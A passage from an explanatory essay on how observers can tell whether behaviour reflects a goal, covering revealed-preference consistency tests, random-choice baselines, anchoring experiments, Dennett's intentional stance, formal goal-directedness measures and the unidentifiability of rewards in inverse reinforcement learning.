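Real shoppers often contradict themselves slightly, so economists usually measure how inconsistent they are. Under Afriat's efficiency index, a bundle counts as turned down only if it cost less than some fraction of what the shopper spent. The shopper's score is the highest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper who turned down $9 bundles on a $12 budget scores 9/12, or 0.75. Someone who never contradicts herself scores 1. Varian suggested 0.95 as the threshold for being nearly consistent, but admitted his reasons were mainly sentimental.

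An experimenter can give the test more power by choosing the budgets. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran a large experiment of this kind with members of a Dutch household panel. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between a blue account and a red one. A computer drew each budget line at random. Every line met at least one axis at 50 tokens or more and neither axis above 100, so the lines often crossed and gave people many chances to contradict themselves. In a similar experiment in 2007, Choi, Kariv and others found that most randomly generated records scored below 0.90.

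In an earlier version of their paper on the Dutch experiment, Choi and colleagues reported that men, younger people, people with higher incomes and people with more education were more consistent. A one-standard-deviation increase in consistency was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This suggests that the scores measure something that matters outside the laboratory. But the researchers treat consistency as a measure of how well people make decisions, which assumes that people have preferences to guide those decisions.

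Cherchye and colleagues asked whether an observer could rule out that a person was choosing at random. They kept the budgets the same but shuffled which proportions of goods the person bought under each one. If she had chosen those proportions without regard to prices, each shuffled record would be as likely as the real one. In one invented record of nine purchases, the efficiency score was 0.984, close to perfect, but 2.49% of the 362,880 possible shuffles scored at least as high.

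They applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people made 50 choices about how much money to keep and how much to give away. They could reject random choice at the 1% level for 72% of the 76 people who chose between themselves and one other person, and for 83% of the 65 who divided money among themselves and two other people. They also applied it to the supermarket purchases of 494 households over as many as 26 four-week periods. Although 84% of these households violated GARP, they too looked consistent, with an average score of 0.95. But the researchers could reject random choice at the 1% level for only 10% of them.

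The supermarket result shows that a score of 0.95 can be weak evidence, because with those prices and budgets many random shoppers would have scored as high. It doesn't show that the other 90% shopped at random. A hypothesis that fits less well can have better support. Cherchye and colleagues tested a narrower hypothesis on the same purchases by assuming that each extra dollar left over for other things was always worth the same to the household. The median score fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but random choices scored so much lower than before that they could reject random choice for 24% of households.

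A failed test is also weaker evidence against a goal than it looks, because a household can fail even when each member has consistent preferences. Cherchye and colleagues describe a household in which Ann always buys twice as much cereal as milk, Bob always buys twice as much milk as cereal, and chance decides who goes shopping. As a unit, the household fits their definition of a random consumer. Suppose it makes the two trips above, with cereal in place of bread. If Bob goes first and Ann goes second, he buys 2.4 cereal and 4.8 milk, and she buys 4.8 cereal and 2.4 milk. Each bundle would have cost $9.60 on the other trip, so the two choices contradict each other. This happens one time in four, compared with one time in nine for the random shopper.

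### Order that comes from the constraints

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that people who choose at random can look orderly as a group. When the price of bread rises, people buy less of it on average, and economists had usually explained this by saying that people maximise utility. But people who chose at random from their budget lines would also buy less on average, because the higher price puts the bundles with the most bread out of reach.

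Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short proof. If people spend a random share of their income on bread, and the average share is ᾱ, then

average bread bought = ᾱ × income / price of bread

so the average must fall as the price rises, whatever the distribution of the shares. With an average share of one half, random shoppers buy 6 bread and 3 milk on average on the first trip, and 3 bread and 6 milk on the second. These are exactly the purchases of someone who maximises "bread × milk". An observer who had only the averages would find a perfectly coherent shopper, though one in nine of the individuals had contradicted himself and none was maximising anything.

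Israel Kirzner replied that Becker had not got rid of rationality. According to Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Kirzner objected that Becker's consumers take prices as given, which leaves unexplained where the prices come from.

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder later tested random choice in a market that produced its own prices (*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, 1993). The market was a double auction, in which buyers make bids, sellers make offers, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that no program could buy for more than the item was worth to it or sell for less than its cost. Efficiency in such a market is the total gain from trade as a share of the largest gain possible. If a buyer values an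 item at $10 and a seller's cost is $4, a trade at any price between the two produces the full gain of $6. With the restriction in place, efficiency was close to 100%. *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* (Gode, Spear and Sunder, 2004) extended the result to markets in which traders exchange two goods for each other.

Gode and Sunder credited the structure of the auction with the market's efficiency, not the traders' motives or intelligence. Critics replied that refusing to trade at a loss is something traders do, not a rule of the market, and that prices in the simulations didn't settle where theory predicts. The result also depended on the market cancelling all outstanding bids and offers after every trade, which kept the programs drawing new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* shows that without this rule, refusing to trade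 at a loss is no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning then improves efficiency sharply, whereas under the original rule it slightly reduces it. An efficient market is therefore better evidence of skilful traders under some rules than under others, and to judge that evidence an observer has to know what random traders would have achieved under the same rules.

### Orderly prices from an arbitrary number

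Another rival explanation, besides random choice, is that people may choose consistently because they remember what they chose before. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including computer accessories, wine and chocolates. They asked the students whether they would buy each product for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, and then the most they would pay for it. Either answer could decide whether a student really bought the product, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

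The 20% of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They ranked the products sensibly, but the amounts they would pay depended on a number unrelated to the products.

The researchers then used a product with no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched sound. They played 132 people a sample and asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Each person then named the payment they would want for hearing the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average price was 40 cents in the first group and 60 cents in the second, and the gap didn't close over nine rounds. But people in both groups asked for more for longer sounds. Across the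 whole experiment, the average prices were about 28, 49 and 66 cents for the three lengths.

In a third experiment, 90 people heard longer sounds, some starting with the shortest and others with the longest. People who priced the 100-second sound first asked for $3.78 on average, but those who priced it last asked for only $2.01. The price of the 600-second sound averaged $5.16 when it came first and $7.15 when it came last. Ariely and colleagues think the first price was largely arbitrary and people then adjusted up or down from it. When groups of six to eight people bid against one another to hear the sounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the groups that had started with different numbers stayed apart.

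Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often have only a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If she agrees, for whatever reason, to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, then to be consistent she has to say that the rare one is worth more than $25. If she remembered all her earlier choices and wanted to respect transitivity, she would never violate it. Her record would satisfy GARP even though her first choice was arbitrary and the others followed from it.

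Later experiments found weaker effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, 2012) found that an irrelevant number had very little effect on what people would pay for ordinary goods, and none on how they valued lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List, 2014) repeated the experiment with the unpleasant sound and found a smaller effect than the original. So it is doubtful that people's valuations are usually as arbitrary as the first results suggested. But even if such arbitrary valuations are rare, a consistency test can't identify them, because someone who sticks to an arbitrary first choice passes it.

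### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a shopper is pursuing a stable preference or choosing at random. Passing a consistency test should change the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | stable preference) / (1 − power)

If someone with a stable preference always passes, the trips for bread and milk give these results:

| Trips at each set of prices | Power against random choice | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a stable preference after a pass |
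|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 2 | 31% | 1.4 | 59% |
| 5 | 75% | 4.1 | 80% |
| 10 | 97% | 29 | 97% |

The last row is strong evidence only against a shopper who is equally likely to pick any point on the line. The shopper who keeps his spending between 40% and 60% always passes, so the test has zero power against him and the odds don't change. The same is true of a shopper whose rule is "spend half on each". His purchases maximise "bread × milk" at any prices and any income, so no list of purchases, however long, could show that he is only following a rule. If milk stopped doing him any good, he would keep buying it, whereas someone who bought milk for its benefits would stop once she found out. Someone who remembers an arbitrary first choice and sticks to it will also pass.

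An observer can learn more from less data if he names the goal in advance. Suppose he predicts that a shopper cares only about bread and will spend at least 95% of her money on it. The random shopper would do that on both trips with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. If she does as predicted, the two trips multiply the odds by 400, compared with 1.1 for the consistency test. She may still be buying bread out of habit, though.

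## How can an explanation by goals be compared with one without?

A consistency test usually compares a stable preference with random choice. But neither the light-turning mouse nor the shopper who spends half his money on each good is choosing at random. To judge whether a goal explains such behaviour, an observer also has to compare the goal with other orderly explanations, on a common scale. Most proposals start from Dennett's idea that an observer is right to attribute a goal when doing so predicts the behaviour better, or more briefly, than the alternatives.

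### Prediction as the standard

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance bases the prediction on the laws of physics and the thing's composition, the design stance on its function, and the intentional stance on what would be rational for it to do, given its beliefs and desires. If someone throws a brick at a man, an observer taking the intentional stance can quickly predict that he will duck. To predict this from the physical stance, the observer would have to trace the light from the brick to the man's eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles.

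In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett asks when a pattern that someone sees in data is really there. He prints a picture of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, and flips some of the dots at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes fewer, unless the list is so long that the whole message reaches 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

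Predicting behaviour from goals can take far less computation than predicting it without them. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule, depending on their eight neighbours. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict the grid by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly, but a person can use it without a computer.

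Two observers can also find different patterns in the same data. One may use a simple pattern and accept many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both could get rich by betting on their predictions. Dennett thinks that two people's accounts of a third person's beliefs and desires might likewise both predict her well for years but disagree about some crucial decision. He thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account is correct.

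Realists about the mind object that predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires doesn't show that they cause it. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern in someone's behaviour comes from matching structures in the brain. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) emphasises that Dennett requires little, since he counts any object as an intentional system if we can usefully predict it by assuming that it will behave rationally.

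Dennett replies first that behaviour can be orderly without an inner copy of the order. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics because selection favoured good wings, not because the principles are written down in the bird. He also replies that to find a predictive pattern of this kind is to find a causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what passers-by take it to mean affects the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters.

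The first reply seems right. Cheese can help cause a mouse's behaviour even if the mouse has no sentence about cheese in its brain, so Fodor asks for more than the causal claim needs. The second reply works for the sign because someone can change its meaning and watch how the crowd responds. It doesn't work for the light-turning mouse, because moving the cheese but not the lamp wouldn't change where the mouse goes.

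### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent when they describe it by a utility function it tries to maximise. Any system can be described both ways. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A neural network that plays Go well is easier to describe as an agent, even if it only reacts to the current board, because describing it as a device takes a vast list of numbers.

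The calculation has three steps.

1. List the possible rules and give each a weight. In the ideal version, a rule whose shortest program is ℓ bits long has weight 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves it. Multiply each weight by the probability of the record under that rule, and add up the results to get D.
2. Do the same for the possible goals to get A. The agent takes a best action for its goal most of the time and makes a mistake the rest of the time, and the calculation averages over all possible error rates.
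3. If agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They moved a triangle around it and asked whether a goal or a rule better described each path. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible rules determined the next move from the last move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle. The numbers below are −ln A and −ln D, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

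| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes balloon midway, if agents keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changes balloon midway, if agents can switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

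The straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The roundabout path favours an agent more, by about 98,000 to 1, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would have had many chances to go wrong on the way. So an inefficient system can still give strong evidence of a goal.

The other rows show that the result depends on which agents and devices are listed. For the path that turned at walls, the device description scored better, but it was compared only with agents that wanted balloons. Orseau and colleagues mention "it wants to avoid walls" as a tempting description, but this wasn't one of the four goals, so the test didn't compare it with the rule. When the triangle changed its target, the result changed from device to agent once the list included agents that could switch targets. The random path was classified as a device with probability 0.92, but an explanation that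 gave each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than both the agent and device descriptions. The calculation assumes that every system is one of the listed agents or devices, so it can't show that both descriptions are poor.

The comparison also depends on how the computation needed for planning is counted. A device description can itself contain a general planning program and a goal, so if only length counts, an agent description can never beat the best device description by more than the length of the planner. Penalising device descriptions for computing time removes this limit, but if agents' planning is not penalised, almost anything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. They acknowledge that the result is a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's background knowledge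 and biases.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than pure chance does. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy means the randomness of a policy. Their worked example is a mouse that has a 0.8 probability of going to the side with the cheese.

First, they choose a decision (which way the mouse goes) and a utility function (1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it). Next, for each level of success the mouse could have, they find the most random policy that achieves it. This adds no assumptions about the mouse beyond how well it does. At the fork, these policies all have the form

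P(towards cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. When β is 0 the mouse picks at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the cheese. In a larger maze, policies of this kind make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, whereas Orseau and colleagues' agents make all mistakes equally often.

Then they find the β that best predicts the mouse. For a mouse that succeeds with probability 0.8, e^β must be four times e^−β, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. Finally, they take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's choices, and subtract the same figure for a coin toss:

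(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − ln 0.5 = 0.69. Since e^0.69 is 2, each of its choices doubles the odds that it has the goal rather than choosing by chance. Each choice by the 0.8 mouse multiplies those odds by about 1.2 on average.

The measure has three properties that MacDermott and colleagues wanted. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because the best β halves and the policy stays the same. With β fixed at 1, the perfect mouse would seem more goal-directed towards cheese worth 2 than towards cheese worth 1. The score is also bounded, from 0 for a policy that picks at random to at most the logarithm of the number of options for each decision. The score is always 0 for a utility function that the system can't affect.

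Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system was pursuing it, just as a positive result is weaker evidence when a statistical test has low power. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, the system had to reach a goal square on a windy grid without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, even the best policy scored lower, because more policies would have done well.

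A mouse that *avoids* the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest giving such a mouse a negative score if the difference matters. It does matter for incompetent agents. *Goal-directedness*, an essay on judging goals as explanations, gives the example of a wasp that flies into a sugar-water trap. "It wants to be trapped" is a better predictor of the wasp's behaviour than "it wants sugar". A weak chess player who usually loses may likewise look as if he is trying to lose. The essay suggests attributing limits as well as goals, such as how many moves ahead the player can see or what the wasp knows about traps. That seems right, but each added limit makes the explanation longer and gives the observer another way to fit the behaviour after the fact.

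### The cost of hindsight

The score of 0.19 assumes that the observer knows the mouse's policy. If he has seen only the ten visits, he knows that it went to the cheese eight times, and 0.8 is just the rate that fits best. At that rate, the probability of the exact sequence of hits and misses is

0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 1/149

The probability for a coin toss is 1/1,024, so the cheese explanation does about 6.9 times better. But a rate chosen afterwards can never do worse than a coin, because the observer could always have chosen 0.5. If he fitted a rate to each mouse in a large group of coin-tossing mice, the factor would average about 4.7. If he had fixed his predictions beforehand, it would average exactly 1, because the mice that happened to fit them would balance the ones that didn't.

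Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over all the rates from 0 to 1. For ten visits, this makes every total from 0 to 10 hits equally likely beforehand. There are 11 possible totals, and 45 ways to arrange two misses among ten visits, so the probability of the sequence is 1/(11 × 45), or 1/495. The factor falls to 1,024/495, or about 2.1. Half of these rates describe mice that avoid the cheese. An observer who had said in advance that the mouse would do better than chance could leave those out, which would raise the factor to 4.0.

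Choosing the goal afterwards lowers the support again. Suppose that on each visit there was also a scent, a noise and a patch of shade, each on one side or the other at random, and that the observer would have been just as ready to name any of these as the goal. The mouse went to the side with each of them five times out of ten. A target that fits only five visits does worse than a coin, by a factor of 0.37, because the average includes rates that such a record makes unlikely. The factor for "it had one of these four goals" is the average of the four:

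(2.07 + 0.37 + 0.37 + 0.37) / 4 ≈ 0.8

The ten visits are now slightly better evidence for chance than for a goal.

| What the observer fixed in advance | Factor in favour of a goal | Probability of a goal, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese, at a rate of 0.8 | 6.9 | 87% |
| Cheese, at any rate above chance | 4.0 | 80% |
| Cheese, at any rate | 2.1 | 67% |
| One of four targets, at any rate | 0.8 | 44% |

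The same thing happens under Dennett's standard. Listing the ten choices one at a time takes 10 bits. "To the cheese, except on the fourth and tenth visits" takes about 9, but saying which of four targets the mouse was after takes another 2. The description is then longer than the list, so it no longer identifies a real pattern.

When MacDermott and colleagues don't know the goal, they score a policy by whichever candidate goal fits it best. This is harmless if they know the whole policy, but if they have only a short record of behaviour, the score will tend to rise as they consider more goals. A mouse that chooses by coin toss has about a 5.5% chance of reaching a given target on at least eight of ten visits, but about a 20% chance of doing so for at least one of four independent targets.

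Hindsight matters much less with more data. If the mouse went to the cheese on 80 visits out of 100, the factor would be about 230 million with the rate fitted afterwards and 23 million with the average over all rates. If the observer had been equally ready to name any of a thousand targets, the support would be divided by at most a thousand. However, the lamp would still fit the data exactly as well as the cheese.

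Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare the probability of getting a policy by drawing a goal at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it with the probability of getting the same policy by drawing policies at random. They generated 10,000 artificial worlds with ten states each, found optimal policies in half of them and used random policies in the others. They then trained a program to tell the two kinds apart. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed put, which the optimal policies did less often. The comparison can provide evidence that a policy has some goal without identifying the goal, but the result depends on which goals the researchers draw from. For example, a policy for a goal that is best served by staying put would look random.

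### Absent cheese, stones and black holes

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It uses several examples to challenge MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which handles some of them better than others.

In the first, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because every route is equally good and wandering at random is as "optimal" as anything else. But the mouse's score is 0. If both directions have the same utility, the formula gives each a probability of 1/2 whatever β is, so assuming the goal predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get there, so all mice would be equally directed towards the cheese. This is a good reason not to take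 a score of 0 as proof that the mouse has no goal, since a hungry mouse may be searching as hard as it can. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because they treat the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and an empty grid provides none.

The second example, a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move, also scores 0, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede. But the stone gets the maximum score of ln 3, or 1.10, if it is on top of the cheese and the model includes three options (stay, left and right). The options then affect whether the stone has the cheese, since someone could push it off, and the stone always "chooses" to stay. To avoid this result, the observer has to decide independently of the score that moving left or right was never something the stone could do.

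The third example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the mouse is "collecting" black holes depends on how we describe the situation. If utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, the score is 0 because both directions end there. If the observer also considers how soon the mouse arrives, or by which route, the score can be above 0. That changes the proposed goal, so it is reasonable for the score to change too.

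Their most damaging objection is that the measure can't distinguish between closely related goals. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger, and it may want it now or later. All of these goals favour the same choice at the fork, so each scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the measure can't favour an end over the means to it. If a mouse's choices affect whether it eats only by affecting which room it enters, its score for the room must be at least as high as its score for the food. The measure can therefore support the claim that the behaviour is not random with respect to cheese, but not the claim that cheese is what the mouse wants. Even a better formula couldn't identify the goal without observations of the mouse in different situations.

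Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that react to each other, so that each has to predict what the other will do. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard go too far when they say that anyone who looks for intentional behaviour will of course find it. Once an observer has fixed the options and the utility function, a mouse that picks at random scores 0, even if the observer hopes to find a goal.

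### Does the answer depend on the observer?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute beliefs as well as goals, which gives the observer even more freedom. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese may be avoiding it, or may want it and believe that it is on the other side. In their framework, an observer attributes to a system an imagined environment and a kind of success within it. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once.

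McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution. If the system's policy involves no randomness, there is also an attribution for which that policy is the only best one. This attribution includes the belief that doing anything else would immediately end all hope of success. It resembles Shah's utility function, except that the belief is odd rather than the goal. McGregor and colleagues present the result as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, because being the best policy for some goal can't distinguish agents from other systems. But Orseau and colleagues also fix the environment and give less weight to complicated goals, and the theorem shows how much their approach depends on those restrictions. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework can't rank one attribution above another.

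It also shows how easily an observer can mistake a goal for a belief. Suppose a man has written to his brother with urgent news. If the letter arrived, as nine letters out of ten do, his brother is at the station, and if it didn't, he is still at home. The man only needs his brother to get the news once, so he should go to the house. An observer who thought he just wanted to meet his brother would conclude that he believed his brother was at home, though he thinks that unlikely. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that wants to succeed at least once can act as if it were certain that it hasn't succeeded yet.

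Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that an observer can judge whether a system is an agent only after choosing a reference frame. The observer has to choose where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use in deciding whether it causes its own actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. For example, a man's stick may be part of him or part of his environment. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues think these goals are meaningless, but say that excluding them requires a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness.

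Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and don't offer a formal definition of a frame or a proof. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that their view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, and therefore not an objective feature of the system. This doesn't quite follow, because a passenger's speed is different relative to the train and relative to the platform, yet both speeds are objective. But physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency, nor a settled way to choose between frames.

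This problem affects the causal claim about a goal less than it affects the label "agent". Two observers may disagree about whether a thermostat adapts, or whether the heater is part of it, and still agree about what the thermostat would do if someone swapped the heater for a cooler.

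## Which goal was it, and what tests would show it?

An observer who is sure that a system has a goal still has to work out which one. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer assigns a number, called a reward, to each situation the system can reach, and the system learns behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the observer tries to infer the reward from the behaviour. Engineers use this method when a skill, such as driving, is easier to demonstrate than to describe. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) adds the example of a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse.

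### Many rewards for one policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that a large set of rewards will fit an agent's behaviour, even if the observer knows the agent's whole policy and knows that it is the best possible policy for the agent's reward.

Imagine a mouse with three rooms in a row: a nest, a passage and a pantry. At each step it can go left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It always heads for the pantry and then stays there. It collects a room's reward every time it arrives or stays, and each step of delay makes a reward worth a tenth less. Its policy is then optimal exactly when

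reward(pantry) ≥ reward(passage)

reward(nest) ≤ 0.1 × reward(passage) + 0.9 × reward(pantry)

All of these rewards meet both conditions:

| Nest | Passage | Pantry | What the mouse wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | To be in the pantry |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | The same, in different units |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | To be out of the nest |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The top two rows describe the same goal on different scales. But wanting the pantry and wanting to leave the nest are different goals, and an experiment can distinguish them. Suppose the mouse can stop in the passage, and the pantry has a trapdoor that sometimes drops it back into the nest. A mouse that wants the pantry will take the risk, but one that only wants to be out of the nest will stay in the passage. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can rearrange the rooms at will needs only a few such experiments to recover the reward, apart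 from its units and zero point.

No experiment of this kind rules out the last row, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. An observer can exclude this reward by assuming something about how the agent chooses between equally good options. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider agents that choose partly at random but make worse mistakes less often. Such an agent would wander if every room had the same reward, so regular trips to the pantry show that the rooms differ in reward. An observer who can watch the agent with two different degrees of impatience, or in environments that differ enough, can recover its reward up to a constant.

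### The goal and the way of choosing

These results depend on knowing how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. People make systematic mistakes as well as random slips. If a man means to leave every party at ten but always stays until midnight, an observer who allows only for random slips will conclude that he wants to stay until midnight.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know how rational an agent is. They explain the agent's behaviour using a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

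Take a mouse at the fork that always goes to the cheese. At least four pairs fit its policy perfectly.

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Cheese | It takes the best option for its goal |
| To avoid cheese | It takes the worst option for its goal |
| Nothing | It follows the rule "go to the cheese" |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It takes the best option for its goal |

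A clumsy mouse would reach the cheese about half the time, whereas a mouse that wants to avoid cheese has to find the worst option on every visit. The last row is Shah's utility function again.

This ambiguity is worse than the one about the lamp, which an observer who knew the whole policy could resolve. These four pairs imply the same behaviour in every situation the mouse could meet, so observing more of its behaviour will not distinguish between them.

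The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help an agent get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about helpers who have no idea which reward is the right one. Whatever such a helper does, the loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss. Since every reward fits the agent's behaviour, watching the agent doesn't reduce this risk unless the helper also assumes something about the agent's planner.

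### Why the simplest pair may be the wrong one

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. The natural measure of simplicity here is the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this measure favours the wrong planner-reward pairs.

Suppose the shortest program for a woman's policy is 10,000 bits long. Any explanation that fits has to generate this policy, so none can be much shorter than that. "She wants nothing and follows this policy" needs the same program and a few extra instructions, say 10 bits, so it is close to the shortest possible. An explanation that we would accept also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes, and how large they are. For one student in Ariely and colleagues' pricing experiment, a full account would have to include how much her social security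 number affected her answers, and why the effect was larger for some products than for others. If such details add 30 bits to the policy, the goalless explanation is 20 bits shorter. If each bit halves an explanation's weight, the goalless one is favoured by 2²⁰, or about a million to one.

Simplicity doesn't rule out the opposite goal either. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation that fits the same behaviour, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting computing time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

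The result depends on the programming language used to measure program length, because someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Given that assumption, they prove that the goalless pair is near the minimum length and that the opposite pair is about as long as the original. They argue but do not prove that the sensible pair is longer than the minimum.

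Calling the shortest pair goalless is also odd, because the shortest program for the mouse's policy may well work by finding the cheese and calculating a route to it. If so, the explanation "it wants nothing and follows this program" only moves the goal from the part labelled "reward" to the part labelled "planner". The same difficulty arose with Orseau and colleagues' device descriptions. An observer who wants to know whether cheese helps cause the behaviour should therefore look at how the program works, whatever its parts are called.

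### The principle of charity

People often agree when they attribute goals to one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. These assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative. Philosophers had proposed assumptions of this kind decades earlier.

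In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson imagines a companion who sees a ketch sail past and admires the "handsome yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each.) The companion may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. What he says depends on both his beliefs and what he means by his words, just as behaviour depends on both a reward and a planner. Davidson's principle of charity is to assume that people are mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, and to use that assumption to work out what they mean.

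In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his principles requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Another, which Lewis calls charity, requires them to be the beliefs and desires that someone with Karl's history ought to have. Charity therefore allows for mistakes that anyone in Karl's position would have made.

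We need both of Lewis's principles to explain the mouse's behaviour at the fork. Requiring the mouse to have good reasons for its choices rules out the hypotheses that it always takes its worst option or that it wants nothing, but not the hypothesis that it wants to make exactly the moves it makes. A mouse with that desire never makes a mistake, so an observer who cared only about rationality would prefer this explanation. Lewis made a similar point in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). A person who looks after her health may want a long life. Or she may want a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants a life with an even number of weeks. If she was born on a Tuesday, her behaviour fits both explanations, and only an assumption about which desires are reasonable rules out the second.

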